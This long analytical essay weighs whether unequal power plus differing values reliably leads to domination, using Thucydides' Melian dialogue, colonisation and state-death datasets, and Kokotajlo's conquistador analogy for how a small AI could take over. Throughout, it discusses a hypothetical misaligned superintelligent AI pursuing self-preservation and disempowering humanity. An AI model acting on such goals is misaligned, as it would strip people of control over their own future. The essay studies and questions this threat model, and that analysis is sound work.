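# Does unequal power combined with different values reliably lead to domination?

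## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Many people who expect advanced artificial intelligence to go badly for humanity argue from history. They point out that when one group of people was much stronger than another and wanted different things, the weaker group suffered. They worry about an AI system that is both superintelligent (far more capable than the best humans at nearly every task) and misaligned (its goals differ from those its makers, or humanity at large, would want it to have). Such a system's relationship to humanity would be roughly like that of the strong group to the weak one. The inference is that if A is much stronger than B and wants different things, A will dominate B.

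The idea is about 2,400 years old. In *The History of the Peloponnesian War*, Thucydides attributed it to Athenian envoys. In the summer of 416 BC, during its war with Sparta, Athens sent 38 ships and some 3,400 soldiers to Melos, an Aegean island that Spartans had colonised and that had stayed out of the Athenian empire. Before any fighting, the envoys told the island's leaders not to appeal to justice. Right is a question only between equals in power, they said, "while the strong do what they can and the weak suffer what they must." The Melians asked to remain neutral. Athens refused and besieged them, and when they surrendered that winter, the Athenians killed the men, sold the women and children into slavery and settled 500 colonists there. Thucydides was in exile at the time and wrote the exchange as he supposed it went, so the Melian dialogue is better evidence of how he thought about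 power than of what either side said.

The current version of the claim is milder. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that peace between two self-preserving parties is stable when each can destroy the other, as with two nuclear-armed states. It then considers what happens once one party can be sure of winning, and says in a single sentence that strong imbalances in human history have "generally turned out badly for the underdog." The paper gives no count of cases and no citation for this, though it does cite work for its nearby remarks on extinct and invasive species. Others, including the economist Robin Hanson, deny that the inference holds. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson grants that robots' values make some difference but thinks worrying about them distracts people from building shared institutions to keep the peace.

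### Three claims in one line

The inference bundles together three claims, and evidence for one of them may be no evidence at all for the others.

1. The power claim: unequal power alone is enough to produce domination.
2. The values claim: once power is unequal, divergent values make domination likelier.
3. The extension claim: the pattern among human groups carries over to humans and AI.

Power is unequal when one party can impose its will on another without an unacceptable sacrifice, and the other cannot do the same in return. The earlier history of Melos shows why the definition must take sacrifice into account. Athens raided the island with 2,000 men in 426 BC, and a year or two later demanded fifteen talents of silver in tribute. Melos refused to pay. Athens already had a far larger navy, but it did not enforce the demand because the war with Sparta was tying up its forces. By 416 a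 truce had freed the troops, and Athens could spare them for an expedition.

A fair test has to measure power by something other than the outcome, such as ships, soldiers, wealth or allies, and only then look at what the stronger party did. Otherwise restraint would itself count as proof of weakness, and nobody could ever find a strong party that held back. According to the envoys, the subjects of Athens reasoned this way. They assumed that a city that kept its independence was strong and that Athens left it alone out of fear.

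The envoys' version of the power claim rested on power alone. Men rule wherever they can by "a necessary law of their nature", they said, and the Melians would behave no differently with the same power. If they were right, the weak party would fare the same whatever the strong party valued. The argument made by Bengio and colleagues does depend on a difference in values. In their account, conflict arises because present training methods may produce AI systems with goals, above all self-preservation, that clash with human interests.

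The word "stronger" in the extension claim is ambiguous. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales separates power-to, the capacity to do a broad range of things, from power-over, the ability to get others to do what they otherwise wouldn't. When one party holds illegitimate power over another, the other has lost something, but a party can gain power-to without anyone losing. A researcher who cures cancer may grow rich and able to do a great deal, and the patients gain as well. The standard reason for expecting AI systems to seek power is that money, technology and other resources help with almost any goal, which concerns only power-to. The quick argument "AI systems will gain power, therefore humans will lose it" is invalid because it switches from power-to to power-over. Bales thinks longer arguments might connect the two, since an AI system could take resources that humans need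 or use its abilities to gain control over them. The historical parallel doesn't supply those arguments, because it starts with groups that already had power over their victims.

### What "reliably" could mean

"Reliably" might mean always, usually, or more often than otherwise. The Athenian envoys meant always when they spoke of a necessary law. Bengio and colleagues wrote "generally", which amounts to usually. In the weakest sense, domination happens more often when the suspected cause is present than when it is absent, though it may be uncommon in both cases.

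Domination could be more common where values diverge without being the usual result. Suppose, for illustration, that strong groups dominated weak ones in 30 of every 100 cases where their values diverged sharply, and in 10 of every 100 where they did not. Domination would then be three times as common where values diverged sharply, but even in those cases most strong groups would not have dominated weak ones.

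Each reading needs different evidence. One clear counterexample refutes "always". To establish "usually", a historian needs a base rate, the share of all comparable cases in which domination occurs, including cases where nothing happened and no historian wrote about it. The comparative reading requires cases that differ in the suspected cause and in little else.

If the power claim means only that domination is more common where power is unequal, it is nearly trivial, because two parties of equal power can't override each other without unacceptable losses. The claim is interesting only if it means that unequal power always or usually leads to domination. The values claim is already a comparison (different values make domination more likely), and it could be true even if the power claim were false.

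The AI argument may require a weaker claim than its more confident supporters suggest. Bengio and colleagues describe the likelihood of catastrophe as unknown and its severity as extreme, and rest their case on precaution. That case might hold even if unequal power and different values raise the risk of domination only modestly. Predicting that a superintelligent AI will dominate humanity requires at least the claim that these conditions "usually" lead to domination, plus the extension claim.

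### What can happen to the weaker party

"Turned out badly" can describe very different outcomes. To test the claim against history, we can define domination as the stronger party using its power to override the weaker party's basic interests or choices. Athens clearly did this to Melos in 416 BC.

Oppression is domination that lasts and that harms a group through law, custom or force. Jim Crow, the regime of racial segregation in the American South, is an example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) describes how ordinary white parents, teachers and salesmen kept it going without deliberate mass coordination, because they thought it served their interests.

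Disenfranchisement means denying or removing a group's formal say in collective decisions, especially the vote. Switzerland, one of the world's richest and most peaceful countries, did not let women vote in federal elections until 1971.

Disempowerment is the loss of the ability to shape one's own future, and it can happen without cruelty or poverty. The terms Athens offered Melos before the siege roughly fit this description. In Thucydides's account, the Melians could keep their land if they became tributary allies. Islands that had already submitted kept their homes and harvests but had lost much of their say over war and peace. For example, allies and islanders supplied close to half of the soldiers Athens landed on Melos.

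Writers use different terms. Bales uses "disenfranchisement" for humanity losing its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation, which is closer to disempowerment than to losing the right to vote. He distinguishes this from "incapacitation", the loss of the ability to build a decent day-to-day life. People could lose their influence over those decisions and still live comfortably.

These distinctions limit what we can conclude from the Melian dialogue. The Athenian envoys claimed it was a law that men *rule* wherever they can. They told the Melians that Athens would gain by not destroying them, and the Athenians carried out the killing only after Melos had refused to submit and lost. Even if the law held without exception, it would imply only that the strong subjugate the weak. An argument that superintelligent AI would exterminate humanity would need a further premise.

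### Domination without any act

As the philosopher Philip Pettit uses the term, one agent can dominate another without doing anything. *Does a Mugger Dominate?* (Gädeke 2020) quotes his 1997 definition, on which one agent has dominating power over another to the extent that it can interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in certain choices that the other is in a position to make. "Arbitrary" roughly means unchecked (Pettit later preferred "uncontrolled"). The standard example is a kind slave owner who never gives an order. The slave may live as he likes, but only as long as the owner is inclined to let him.

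On Pettit's definition of domination, the power claim is nearly true by the meaning of the words. Under the definition of unequal power, A can impose its will on B and bear the consequences, so A has the capacity to interfere in B's choices. B cannot do the same in return, so B has no check of its own on A. Pettit's definition requires very little more than this.

Only nearly, because a court, a treaty or a third power might still hold A to account. Pettit also adds two limits: the capacity must be more or less ready to use, and its holder must know about it. A villain who left his gun at home dominates nobody in the park, and neither does a man who is carrying one in his bag without realising it. These gaps are narrow. Bales reaches much the same verdict about AI. Once such systems control crucial military and economic machinery, he takes the potential for domination to be fairly clear,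 and he moves on to whether they would exercise it. (The philosopher Robert Sparrow holds that the bare potential is already something to avoid.)

If domination means having others at one's mercy, then Athens dominated every weaker island within easy reach, whether it destroyed them or never sent a ship. Unequal power then leads to domination by definition, and history can neither support nor refute the claim. Living at another's mercy may well be an evil in itself, as Pettit argues, but the historical argument is about what strong groups went on to do. The condition therefore needs a separate name, "domination as capacity".

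Several philosophers think Pettit's definition is too broad. Gädeke cites Ian Shapiro, who holds that a capacity to interfere creates only the potential for domination, and Marilyn Friedman, who would require actual or attempted interference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this worry "cheap domination". Keith Dowding points out that at any moment some coalition of other people could stop any given person from doing what he or she wants. If the capacity to interfere is enough for domination, everybody is always dominated, and it is hard to see why being dominated would be grounds for complaint.

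Gädeke offers a different repair, keeping the idea that domination requires no act but insisting that the capacity rest on laws or social norms that persistently empower one side and disempower the other. A slave may be stronger and cleverer than his owner, but the law of ownership puts him in the owner's power. A mugger with no such backing has a passing advantage over his victim and does not dominate her. On her account, the power claim is no longer nearly a tautology, because a stronger group may or may not turn a momentary advantage into lasting laws or norms that favor it, and historians can check whether it did.

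### Three things that pass for value divergence

Values diverge when the parties want different outcomes as ends in themselves, whether or not those outcomes conflict in practice. This definition covers at least three situations with very different consequences.

The parties may have different tastes that never collide. A fishing people and a hill people who worship different gods and eat different food have no reason to fight on that account. Or they may have rival claims to the same resource, such as the only good harbour on the coast, and may be fighting because their tastes are the same. Or the stronger party may be indifferent to the weaker party's welfare. It then bears the weaker party no ill will, but has no reason to stop when its own projects do harm. Bengio and colleagues point to the species that human activity is now wiping out unintentionally. Indifference is most dangerous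 where the stronger party doesn't need the weaker one, since, as they also note, a predator that hunts the prey it lives on to extinction harms itself.

Similar values can offer the weaker side little protection, because wanting the same kind of thing as someone else differs from wanting them to have it. Athens and Melos were Greek cities with similar values. Both prized freedom, but each wanted it for itself. When the Athenian envoys argued that Melos's submission would be good for both sides, the Melians asked how serving could be as good for them as ruling would be for Athens.

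Likewise, an AI system that valued its own survival the way humans value theirs would share a human value and could be a dangerous rival because of it. Bengio and colleagues warn that superhuman capabilities combined with even ordinary human self-preservation instincts could be a serious danger. A system with completely alien tastes would be much less of a threat if it also wanted people to get what they want. Measures of how much two groups differ in language or religion mostly capture differences in taste. They could be zero for two groups that claim the same harbour, and they reveal little about whether the stronger group cares what happens to the weaker one.

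## Choosing historical cases without picking the outcome

Finding out how often strong groups dominate weak ones requires choosing which groups to look at. People who argue about AI have made very different choices.

Daniel Kokotajlo, writing in 2020 for the research group AI Impacts, picked three expeditions from the early sixteenth century. Hernán Cortés landed in Yucatán in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, and two years later he took the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlán. Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers. He promised the emperor that he came in peace, ambushed him at their meeting, and ruled through him and later through puppets. Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers and, in several battles, fewer cannons than his enemies, but by 1513 he had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean. Kokotajlo concludes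 that a small force with only somewhat better technology and cunning can occasionally conquer a large part of the world. He thinks this makes it less implausible that a small AI could do the same without godlike powers.

The list is easy to extend. Writers who share the worry add the British colonization of Australia, the Norman conquests of England and Sicily, the partition of Africa, the Manchu conquest of Ming China, and the East India Company's rise from trading firm to ruler of much of India. Some also include the spread of invasive brown tree snakes across Guam.

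People who expect a gentler outcome cite their own cases, mostly animals. Humans could wipe out bees but need them for pollination. Swimmers mostly keep away from jellyfish, and hardly anyone thinks about plankton. They argue that humans cooperate with, avoid or ignore nearly every species on Earth, and that catastrophes are a very small share of cases. But they admit that human indifference has harmed the plants and animals of the rainforest.

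### What the conquistadors are evidence of

Kokotajlo's cases are odd examples of the strong crushing the weak, because the conquerors were weaker by most ordinary measures. In the final assault on Tenochtitlán, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies, many of whom resented Aztec rule. The defenders had between 80,000 and 300,000 warriors. By number of soldiers, the Spaniards alone were very weak, and the two coalitions were roughly similar. The aftermath fits the historical argument better, because the Spaniards then broke their treaties with those allies and took control of the whole region.

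Kokotajlo doesn't think weapons alone explain the victories. He doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and expert training would have conquered Mexico. He guesses, as a non-expert, that the Europeans also had more practice at this kind of conquest. Pizarro could copy Cortés, and the Portuguese had spent a century taking ports and building forts around Africa.

His critics think he left out the main cause, disease. Smallpox killed the Inca emperor and his heir before Pizarro arrived, and the struggle over the succession became the civil war that Pizarro exploited. The critics also point to Africa, where Europeans had many of the same advantages but conquered little of the interior until the late nineteenth century, after quinine gave them some protection against malaria.

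Kokotajlo replies that Afonso won without an epidemic. In Mexico, he says, smallpox arrived only after Cortés had taken the emperor hostage, and it struck the Spaniards' allies as well as their enemies. He adds that even if disease had killed nine people in ten, the survivors would have vastly outnumbered the Spaniards. The critics answer that a society which loses nine-tenths of its people loses an even larger share of its strength, because too few people are left to pass on orders or bring in the harvest. The timing supports Kokotajlo on Mexico, but the critics have the better argument on Peru, because the epidemic helped cause the disorder that let 168 men in. Kokotajlo allows that the lesson may be about moderate advantages combined with general chaos.

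He also anticipates the charge of cherry-picking. He argues that three such conquerors from one corner of Europe within a few decades can't be a coincidence, and that he didn't pick them from among many failures. The Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas, and there was only one Indian Ocean for the Portuguese to try to conquer. He hadn't heard of Afonso when he began writing. He predicted from Cortés and Pizarro that a similar story must exist, then looked for one and found it.

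This is a decent argument against luck as the explanation, but a poor test of the prediction. Kokotajlo looked for a conquest rather than for failed expeditions, which could have counted against the prediction. Asian powers expelled some would-be colonisers, as Ertan, Putterman and Fiszbein (2012) note in *Determinants and Economic Consequences of Colonization*. The Sultan of Oman, for example, took Oman and Zanzibar back from the Portuguese in 1650. Choosing cases this way hardly weakens Kokotajlo's own conclusion, because one genuine example is enough to show that something is "occasionally possible". It is a serious problem if someone uses the same three stories to show that strong groups *usually* dominate weak ones.

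### How a list misleads in either direction

Cases chosen for their outcome can't show how often domination happens. Suppose history contains 200 pairs of groups in which one side was much stronger, and the stronger side dominated the weaker in 40 of them, a base rate of 20%. A writer who collects 20 famous conquests will find domination in all 20, while one who collects 20 long friendships between large and small neighbours will find it in none. Both may have every fact right, but neither sample can be used to estimate the base rate. Adding another 15 conquests to the first list wouldn't help, because they would also come from the 40 pairs that ended in domination.

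Selecting on the outcome also makes it hard to identify causes. Suppose the two sides had different religions in 36 of the 40 pairs that ended in domination and in 144 of the 160 that didn't. Domination then occurred in 36 of the 180 pairs with different religions and in 4 of the 20 with the same religion. That is 20% either way, so religion made no difference. Someone who studied only the 40 pairs that ended in domination couldn't discover this, and might well blame religion because the sides had different religions in 90% of those pairs.

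The opposite mistake is to pad the count. If we add to the 200 pairs another 1,800 that never competed for anything, such as a mountain kingdom and an island chain on opposite sides of the world, the same 40 cases of domination drop from 20% of the total to 2%. The argument from plankton has this fault. The sea contains an enormous number of species that people have never come across, so the share of catastrophes in a count by species was bound to be tiny. The share would be much higher among species living on land that people wanted to farm.

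A fair count therefore needs a rule for which pairs to include, and the researcher has to set it before looking at how the pairs ended. One reasonable rule is to include a pair if the stronger side could reach the weaker one and the weaker side had something the stronger could use, such as land, labour or a harbour. A peaceful pair that meets this rule should stay in the count even if the stronger side seems to have had no interest in the weaker one, because it may have wanted the harbour and found it cheaper to pay the harbour dues than to seize it. Dropping that pair would remove a case of restraint, which the count should include.

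No dataset discussed below follows this rule exactly, but each includes cases in which nothing happened, which makes it much better evidence than a list of conquests.

### States that died and states that didn't

In *The Return of Conquest?* (Fazal 2022), the political scientist Tanisha Fazal defines state death as a state's formal loss of control over its foreign policy to another state, as when Japan annexed Korea. Between 1816 and 1945, a state disappeared on average every three years, and about a quarter of all states died violently at some point. About half the states that have died violently since 1816 later came back.

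How large the risk looks depends on how it is expressed. Fazal says there were about a third as many states then as now, which implies roughly 65 at a typical moment. One death every three years among 65 states is a risk of about one in 200 per state per year, which compounds to nearly even odds of death over 130 years. The same deaths look rarer if we count pairs of states. Sixty-five states form 2,080 pairs, so there was about one death per year for every 6,000 pairs. But most of those pairs resembled Paraguay and Siam, which had no practical way of harming each other, so counting them repeats the mistake of padding.

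The share of states that died also depends on which states and which deaths are counted. Half the countries on a map of 1816 no longer exist, according to the publisher's description of Fazal's book *State Death*. That figure covers only states that already existed in 1816 and includes any that merged peacefully. It is compatible with the figure of a quarter, which is the share of violent deaths among all the states of the period, including those founded late that had less time to die.

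Fazal (2004), in *State Death in the International System*, used event history analysis, which estimates how the risk of an event changes with circumstances over time. She found only a tenuous relationship between a state's power and its survival. Lemke (2025), in *How States Die*, found that state strength was unrelated to state death. Fazal did find that buffer states, those caught between two rivals, were significantly more likely to die. Each rival feared that the other would take the buffer first, and neither could credibly promise to leave it alone.

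These findings count against a simple version of the power claim, but less than they seem to, because a state's overall strength is not the same as its strength relative to its most dangerous neighbour. A middling power next to an empire may be in more danger than a weak state surrounded by other weak states.

The choice of cases also depends on which states the source list includes. The standard list, from the Correlates of War project, counted a state before 1920 only if it had diplomatic relations with Britain and France. Griffiths and Butcher (2013) object in *Introducing the International System(s) Dataset (ISD), 1816–2011* that this left out entire regional systems of states. Their own criteria produced 100 completely new cases. The second version of their dataset, which Butcher and Griffiths (2020) introduced in *States and their international relations since 1816*, raised the total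 from 363 states to 482. According to Our World in Data, it includes states with as few as 10,000 people if they controlled their own territory and their peers recognised them.

*Before Colonization* counts about 219 states in 1820, according to the Asian Review of Books. On the book's Rorotoko page (2025), co-author Butcher says that most quantitative studies covering the nineteenth century rely on about a tenth of the states that existed. Most of the missing states were in Africa and Asia, and they had largely disappeared by the early twentieth century. He suggests this may be the largest extinction of states in history.

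*State Membership in the International System* describes how Fazal fixed part of this problem by searching British and French archives for treaties and adding the states that had signed them, provided they met the register's population threshold. Small states and those that never signed such a treaty are still missing. If most of the missing states died by conquest, as Butcher's account suggests, a quarter is too low for the world as a whole. It could also be too high, because an imperial power was more likely to sign a treaty with a state it already wanted to take over. Fazal mentions that Britain made treaties with Sindh, Nagpur and Punjab but never set up diplomatic missions there, and that this kind of slight often preceded an invasion.

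Lemke drops the requirement of recognition altogether. He counts any state-like body that controls a populated territory, including what he calls territorial contenders. Gleditsch, in a note on the book, gives Somaliland as an example. This definition greatly increases the number of state deaths. It also changes what counts as one, since a government's defeat of a rebel enclave on its own territory now qualifies.

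Even a perfect list of states would miss many cases of domination. When the Soviet Union invaded Hungary in 1956, it installed a friendlier government and claimed no territory. Hungary would remain on the list even though Moscow had plainly overridden its choices.

### Who escaped colonisation

Ertan and colleagues checked whether Western European powers had ever colonised each of 111 countries outside Europe. The sample included every such country with more than half a million people and adequate data, and covered about 95% of the world's population outside Europe. Western Europeans colonised 92 of the 111 countries, or 83%. The 19 exceptions included China, Japan, Thailand, Nepal, Iran and Turkey.

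That figure understates foreign rule, because the paper covers only Western European empires. Seven of the 19 exceptions are countries in Central Asia and the Caucasus that Russia colonised, and two more, South Korea and Taiwan, came under Japanese rule. Counting those nine raises the total to 101 of 111, or 91%. It would be higher still if we counted China as a case of domination, because Western powers forced lopsided treaties on it without colonising the whole country.

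The study is also useful because it measures how developed each society was around 1500 by three indicators: how long its people had farmed, how long they had lived under a state, and which technologies they used, such as writing, ploughs, firearms and steel. None of these depends on who later conquered whom, so together they give a rough but fair measure of power. Societies that scored higher on any one of the indicators were less likely to become colonies, although the results for statehood and technology were statistically weak. The published version, *Who was colonized and when?* (Ertan, Fiszbein and Putterman 2016), reaches the same conclusion about all three.

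This supports the weaker version of the power claim, that a wider gap makes domination more likely. Geography also seems to have mattered. By the paper's measure of fit, the three development indicators alone explain about a quarter of the variation in which countries became colonies, while distance from Europe, latitude and malaria alone explain about half. A mile of land protected a country roughly eleven to sixteen times as much as a mile of sea, which is close to some estimates of how much more it cost to move goods by land than by sea before the railways. Afghanistan and Mongolia, for example, were hard for an army to reach. Any measure of unequal power should therefore include distance, which a comparison of technology alone leaves out.

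Development mattered here, although strength barely mattered in Fazal's data. One plausible explanation is that the gaps differed in size. Ertan and colleagues compare Europe with societies ranging from Ming China to foraging bands in Australia. Fazal's list contains mostly states that Europeans had at least dealt with by treaty, so it includes fewer extreme mismatches.

I would be careful with the 83% for two reasons that have nothing to do with Russia or Japan.

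A handful of neighbouring countries did all the colonising, and they copied and competed with each other, so the 92 colonies are closer to one large event than to 92 independent cases. The count also uses today's countries, many of which colonisers created. Nigeria counts once, though West Africa had many states before colonial rule. The United States counts once as a colony that became independent, though the people who gained independence were mostly descendants of the colonisers. Counting peoples instead of countries would include what happened to the Native Americans.

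### Groups inside states

Some domination happens within a country and doesn't change its borders. *Integrating Data on Ethnicity, Geography and Conflict* (Vogt, Bormann and colleagues, 2015) describes the Ethnic Power Relations data, which rate ethnic groups' access to state power each year. The 2019 edition covers more than 800 groups between 1946 and 2017. The ratings range from groups that control the government alone to groups that the state openly discriminates against. Groups that share power peacefully are also rated every year, so the data include uneventful cases that a list of atrocities would leave out.

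Under the variable *epr_excluded*, which maps these data onto a grid, a group counts as excluded if it is either powerless or discriminated against, though these conditions are quite different. A powerless group has no share in the national government, which is disempowerment in the sense used here, but the state may otherwise leave it alone. Discrimination is much closer to oppression. The variable also omits groups without a distinct home region, such as those scattered across a country.

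The data don't yield one natural base rate. A group that the government shut out for 10 of the 70 years counts as a full case of exclusion if we ask whether exclusion ever happened, but as one-seventh of a case if we count years. The choice of groups also pushes the rate of exclusion up, because the researchers include only "politically relevant" ones, meaning those that some organisation represents in national politics or that the state discriminates against. A minority that the state doesn't discriminate against and no organisation represents may be left out.

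Access to government is itself a kind of power, so a researcher testing whether stronger groups exclude weaker ones would need another measure of strength, such as a group's numbers or wealth before it took office.

### The range a careful reader could defend

All these counts start too late to include some peoples. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 weak peoples lived beside strong ones in 1500, and that the strong ones had absorbed 60 of them by 1800 and 10 more by 1945. A historian who starts in 1800 finds that 10 of 40 were absorbed, or 25%, while one who starts in 1500 finds 70 of 100, or 70%. The survivors in 1800 may also have been unusually remote or unusually good at defending themselves, which would make their record a poor guide to the others. The Ethnic Power Relations data begin in 1946, when many peoples had long ceased to exist as separate groups.

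The main figures are as follows.

| What the researcher counts | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|
| States that died violently (Fazal) | 1816–1945 | about 25% |
| State deaths per state per year (calculated from Fazal) | 1816–1945 | about 0.5% |
| Non-European countries that Western Europeans colonised (Ertan and colleagues) | from the 15th century to the 20th | 83% |
| The same, with Russian and Japanese rule added | from the 15th century to the 20th | 91% |
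| States that died violently (Fazal) | since 1945 | close to zero |

For the era of conquest, a base rate anywhere from about 25% to 90% over a society's whole lifetime is defensible. The lower end fits states that the European powers recognised and dealt with, while the upper end fits societies outside Europe that expanding empires could reach. Many of those societies never appeared on the older lists of states. Restraints on strong states have kept the rate of outright conquest very low since 1945, but a powerful country can still dominate another without conquering it, as happened in Hungary.

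The Athenian envoys' "always" is wrong by any of these ways of counting, since Britain and France were far stronger than Thailand and neither colonised it. The negligible rate that comes from counting plankton is wrong too. "Usually" is right about the centuries of European expansion. For recognised states, it is wrong if domination means the violent death of a state, but it might be right if domination includes puppet governments and forced treaties, which Fazal's figures were not designed to count.

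## Testing whether difference in values adds to the danger of unequal power

The European empires were much stronger than most of the societies they colonised and very different from them in language, religion and custom, so their record can't show whether the differences mattered. If strong groups take over weak ones regardless of what either believes, the Spaniards would have conquered Mexico even if it had already been Catholic and Spanish-speaking.

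To test whether different values add to the danger, a researcher has to compare pairs of groups with about the same gap in power. The researcher would sort the pairs by whether the two groups had similar or different values, then compare how often the stronger group dominated in each set. The table shows one possible result, with invented rates of domination.

| | Similar values | Different values |
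|---|---|---|
| Small power gap | 5% | 5% |
| Large power gap | 20% | 50% |

Each row compares similar and dissimilar pairs at the same gap in power. The claim that different values add to the danger depends mainly on the bottom row, where the gap is large. Different values add 30 percentage points to the danger there and nothing when the gap is small. If the bottom row showed 35% for both kinds of pair, different values would add nothing, and if it showed 50% for similar pairs and 20% for dissimilar ones, similar values would be more dangerous.

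A researcher who ignores power can find an effect of values where none exists. Suppose domination occurs in 5% of pairs with a small power gap and 40% of pairs with a large one, whether or not their values differ. Suppose also that 20 of every 100 pairs with similar values have a large gap, compared with 80 of every 100 pairs with dissimilar values. Then 12 of the 100 similar pairs end in domination, and 33 of the 100 dissimilar ones do. Different values appear to nearly triple the danger, but the whole increase comes from large power gaps being more common among dissimilar pairs. Anyone who cites the fate of the Aztecs as proof that alien values are deadly could be making this mistake.

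### Measuring how different two groups are

There are no surveys of the values of past peoples such as the Aztecs, so researchers need a stand-in. *War and Relatedness* (Spolaore and Wacziarg 2013) uses ancestry. Its measure, genetic distance, compares how common the variants of certain genes are in two populations. Natural selection doesn't act on these genes, so differences build up by chance at a fairly steady rate and show roughly how long ago the two populations separated. Among the 42 populations in the paper's source data, the Danes and the English are the closest pair, and the Mbuti Pygmies and Papua New Guineans are the furthest apart.

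The measure relies on parents handing down customs and tastes along with their genes, not on these genes shaping anyone's values. Peoples that separated recently should therefore still want similar things. Spolaore and Wacziarg cite some support for this from Desmet and colleagues, who found that genetically closer European populations gave more similar answers to 430 survey questions about family, religion and morals.

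Surveys measure values most directly, but that survey dates from 2005 and the finding covers only Europe. People's answers about family and morals are also weak evidence of whether they think it acceptable to rob a neighboring country.

Language and religion are easier to trace back. Spolaore and Wacziarg place each language on a family tree with up to 15 levels and each religion on a tree with up to five, and count the levels that two countries share. But conquerors spread their languages, so two countries can look similar because one used to rule the other. Magyar rulers imposed their language on Hungary, and many former colonies speak English, French or Spanish. The religious trees place Catholics and Protestants close together, even though they fought each other in the wars of the Reformation.

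These measures are also only weakly correlated, so a result for one may not hold for the others. In the same data, genetic distance has a correlation of 0.20 with linguistic distance and 0.17 with religious distance.

These measures all describe whole populations, although rulers usually decide whom to attack. South Africa counts as genetically distant from Europe because most South Africans are black, but a white elite of European descent ran its wars that appear in the data.

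### Related peoples fight more

Spolaore and Wacziarg compared 13,175 pairs of countries from 1816 to 2001. Of these, 744 pairs had at least one militarised conflict and 275 had a full war (more than 1,000 battle deaths). Almost 54% of the warring pairs fell in the most closely related quarter of the genetic scale, compared with the roughly 25% expected if ancestry were irrelevant. Only ten fell in the most distant quarter, and seven of those involved South Africa.

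Neighbours tend to be related and have more chances to fight, which could explain why related pairs fight more. The study therefore adjusted for shared borders, distance, access to a common sea and several other geographic facts. Before these adjustments, a one-standard-deviation rise in genetic distance went with a 69% lower chance that a pair had ever been in conflict. After them, the chance was 24% lower, a fall from about 5.6% to about 4.3% for an average pair. Geography explained most of the raw pattern, but the remaining link appeared both before and after 1900, and among pairs with no European member.

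Spolaore and Wacziarg also found that countries further apart in religion fought less, while linguistic distance made no clear difference once they accounted for ancestry. An earlier study by Henderson had found that countries with similar religions fought less. Spolaore and Wacziarg suggest that the results may differ because Henderson used a smaller sample and a cruder measure, and adjusted for no geographic factor except shared borders.

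They explain the result with two people sharing a chicken sandwich and a ham sandwich. Both want the chicken if they have the same tastes, but they take one each if their tastes differ. States have mostly fought over things that only one of them can have, such as cities, farmland and harbours, so states with similar tastes should clash more often.

In their model, a state's expected gain from fighting is *pb* − *c*, where *p* is its chance of winning, *b* is the value it puts on the prize and *c* is the cost of war. Its chance of winning equals its share of the two sides' combined military strength. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of prize. Each state values its favourite kind at 100 and the other at 60, and war costs each side 40. If the states are equally strong, *p* is one half, so the expected gain is 50 − 40 = 10 from fighting for the favourite kind and 30 − 40 = −10 from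 fighting for the other. Each state therefore fights only for its favourite kind, and war breaks out only when the prize on offer is the favourite kind of both. States with identical tastes go to war half the time, and states with unrelated tastes go to war a quarter of the time.

Spolaore and Wacziarg derive this result for states of equal strength, but the same formula gives a very different answer when one state is nine times as strong as the other. The strong state gains 90 − 40 = 50 by fighting for its favourite prize and 54 − 40 = 14 by fighting for the other kind, so it will demand either. The weak state loses at least 30 by resisting, so it gives way. The strong state therefore gets whatever it demands without a war, and tastes don't affect the outcome.

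A dataset of wars would record that outcome as peace, just as it would have if the Melians had accepted the Athenian terms. Counting wars is therefore a poor way to measure domination when the gap in power is large, and the claim about values concerns those cases.

The study does take some account of power. It uses an index that combines each country's population, city population, iron and steel output, energy production, soldiers and military spending in each year. Adding the difference between the two countries' scores barely changed the effect of ancestry, which was already smaller in this year-by-year version, at about 8.5% for each standard deviation. The study also found no sign that ancestry mattered more or less when one of the pair was a major power. This is the closest this literature comes to filling in the bottom row of the table, but the outcome is still conflict between states,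 so a colonial army's campaign against a people without a recognised state would not be counted.

Among countries that share a border, however, there was some evidence that greater genetic distance went with more conflict. The authors warn against making much of this, since only 153 of the pairs that fought were neighbours. But a strong state can most easily dominate its neighbours, so it would be rash to conclude from the worldwide average that being different makes them safer.

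### Slaves, wives and the people next door

Slavery is a better test in one respect, because the gap in power between master and slave is about as wide as any can be. Patterson's *Slavery and Social Death* (2017, first published in 1982) compares slaveholding societies around the world. According to The New York Review of Books, he started with the anthropologist George Murdock's sample of 186 world cultures and coded the 66 slaveholding societies that had enough evidence to study.

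One of his comparisons concerns the peculium, property that a slave could hold and use while the master kept the ultimate claim to it. Among 44 societies with adequate data, about 31 recognised and encouraged the practice and about 13 gave it little support. Those 13 were also the most brutal to their slaves in general. Neither race nor ethnicity was significantly related to whether a society encouraged the practice.

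The kind of work slaves did had more influence on whether masters allowed them a peculium, property that a slave could use but not legally own. Fishing communities, where slaves did menial jobs under the master's eye, were the most likely to restrict it. Herding peoples, who often left slaves alone for long stretches to grow crops, were the most likely to encourage it. Patterson attributes this to the herders' need for slaves to work hard unsupervised.

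This doesn't show that ethnic difference is harmless. Every society in the sample kept slaves, so comparing them can't show whether ethnic difference made people more likely to enslave each other in the first place. With only 44 societies, the comparison could also miss a moderate effect of ethnicity.

Sharing a religion with the master helped slaves a little. The medieval Church required masters to baptise their slaves and urged them to respect slave marriages, but it allowed the sale of Christians as long as the buyer was not a Jew or a Muslim. Masters recognised unions between slaves in 97% of the societies Patterson studied, but this recognition did not give the parents custody of their children in any of them.

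Men have dominated women even where there is no ethnic difference between them. Men and women of one community speak the same language and usually follow the same religion, and brothers and sisters have the same ancestors. By any of the measures above, the distance between them is close to zero. Yet Patterson notes that throughout the precapitalist world, and in many modern societies, the male head of a household had the power to physically punish his wife. Swiss men long denied the federal vote to their own daughters, wives and mothers.

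So cultural distance isn't necessary for domination. We can't use women's history to test whether it makes domination worse, because there is no society in which the men and the women came from different civilisations. That history does show that a husband and wife can be rivals, as Athens and Melos were, if both want the final say over the household's money and movements.

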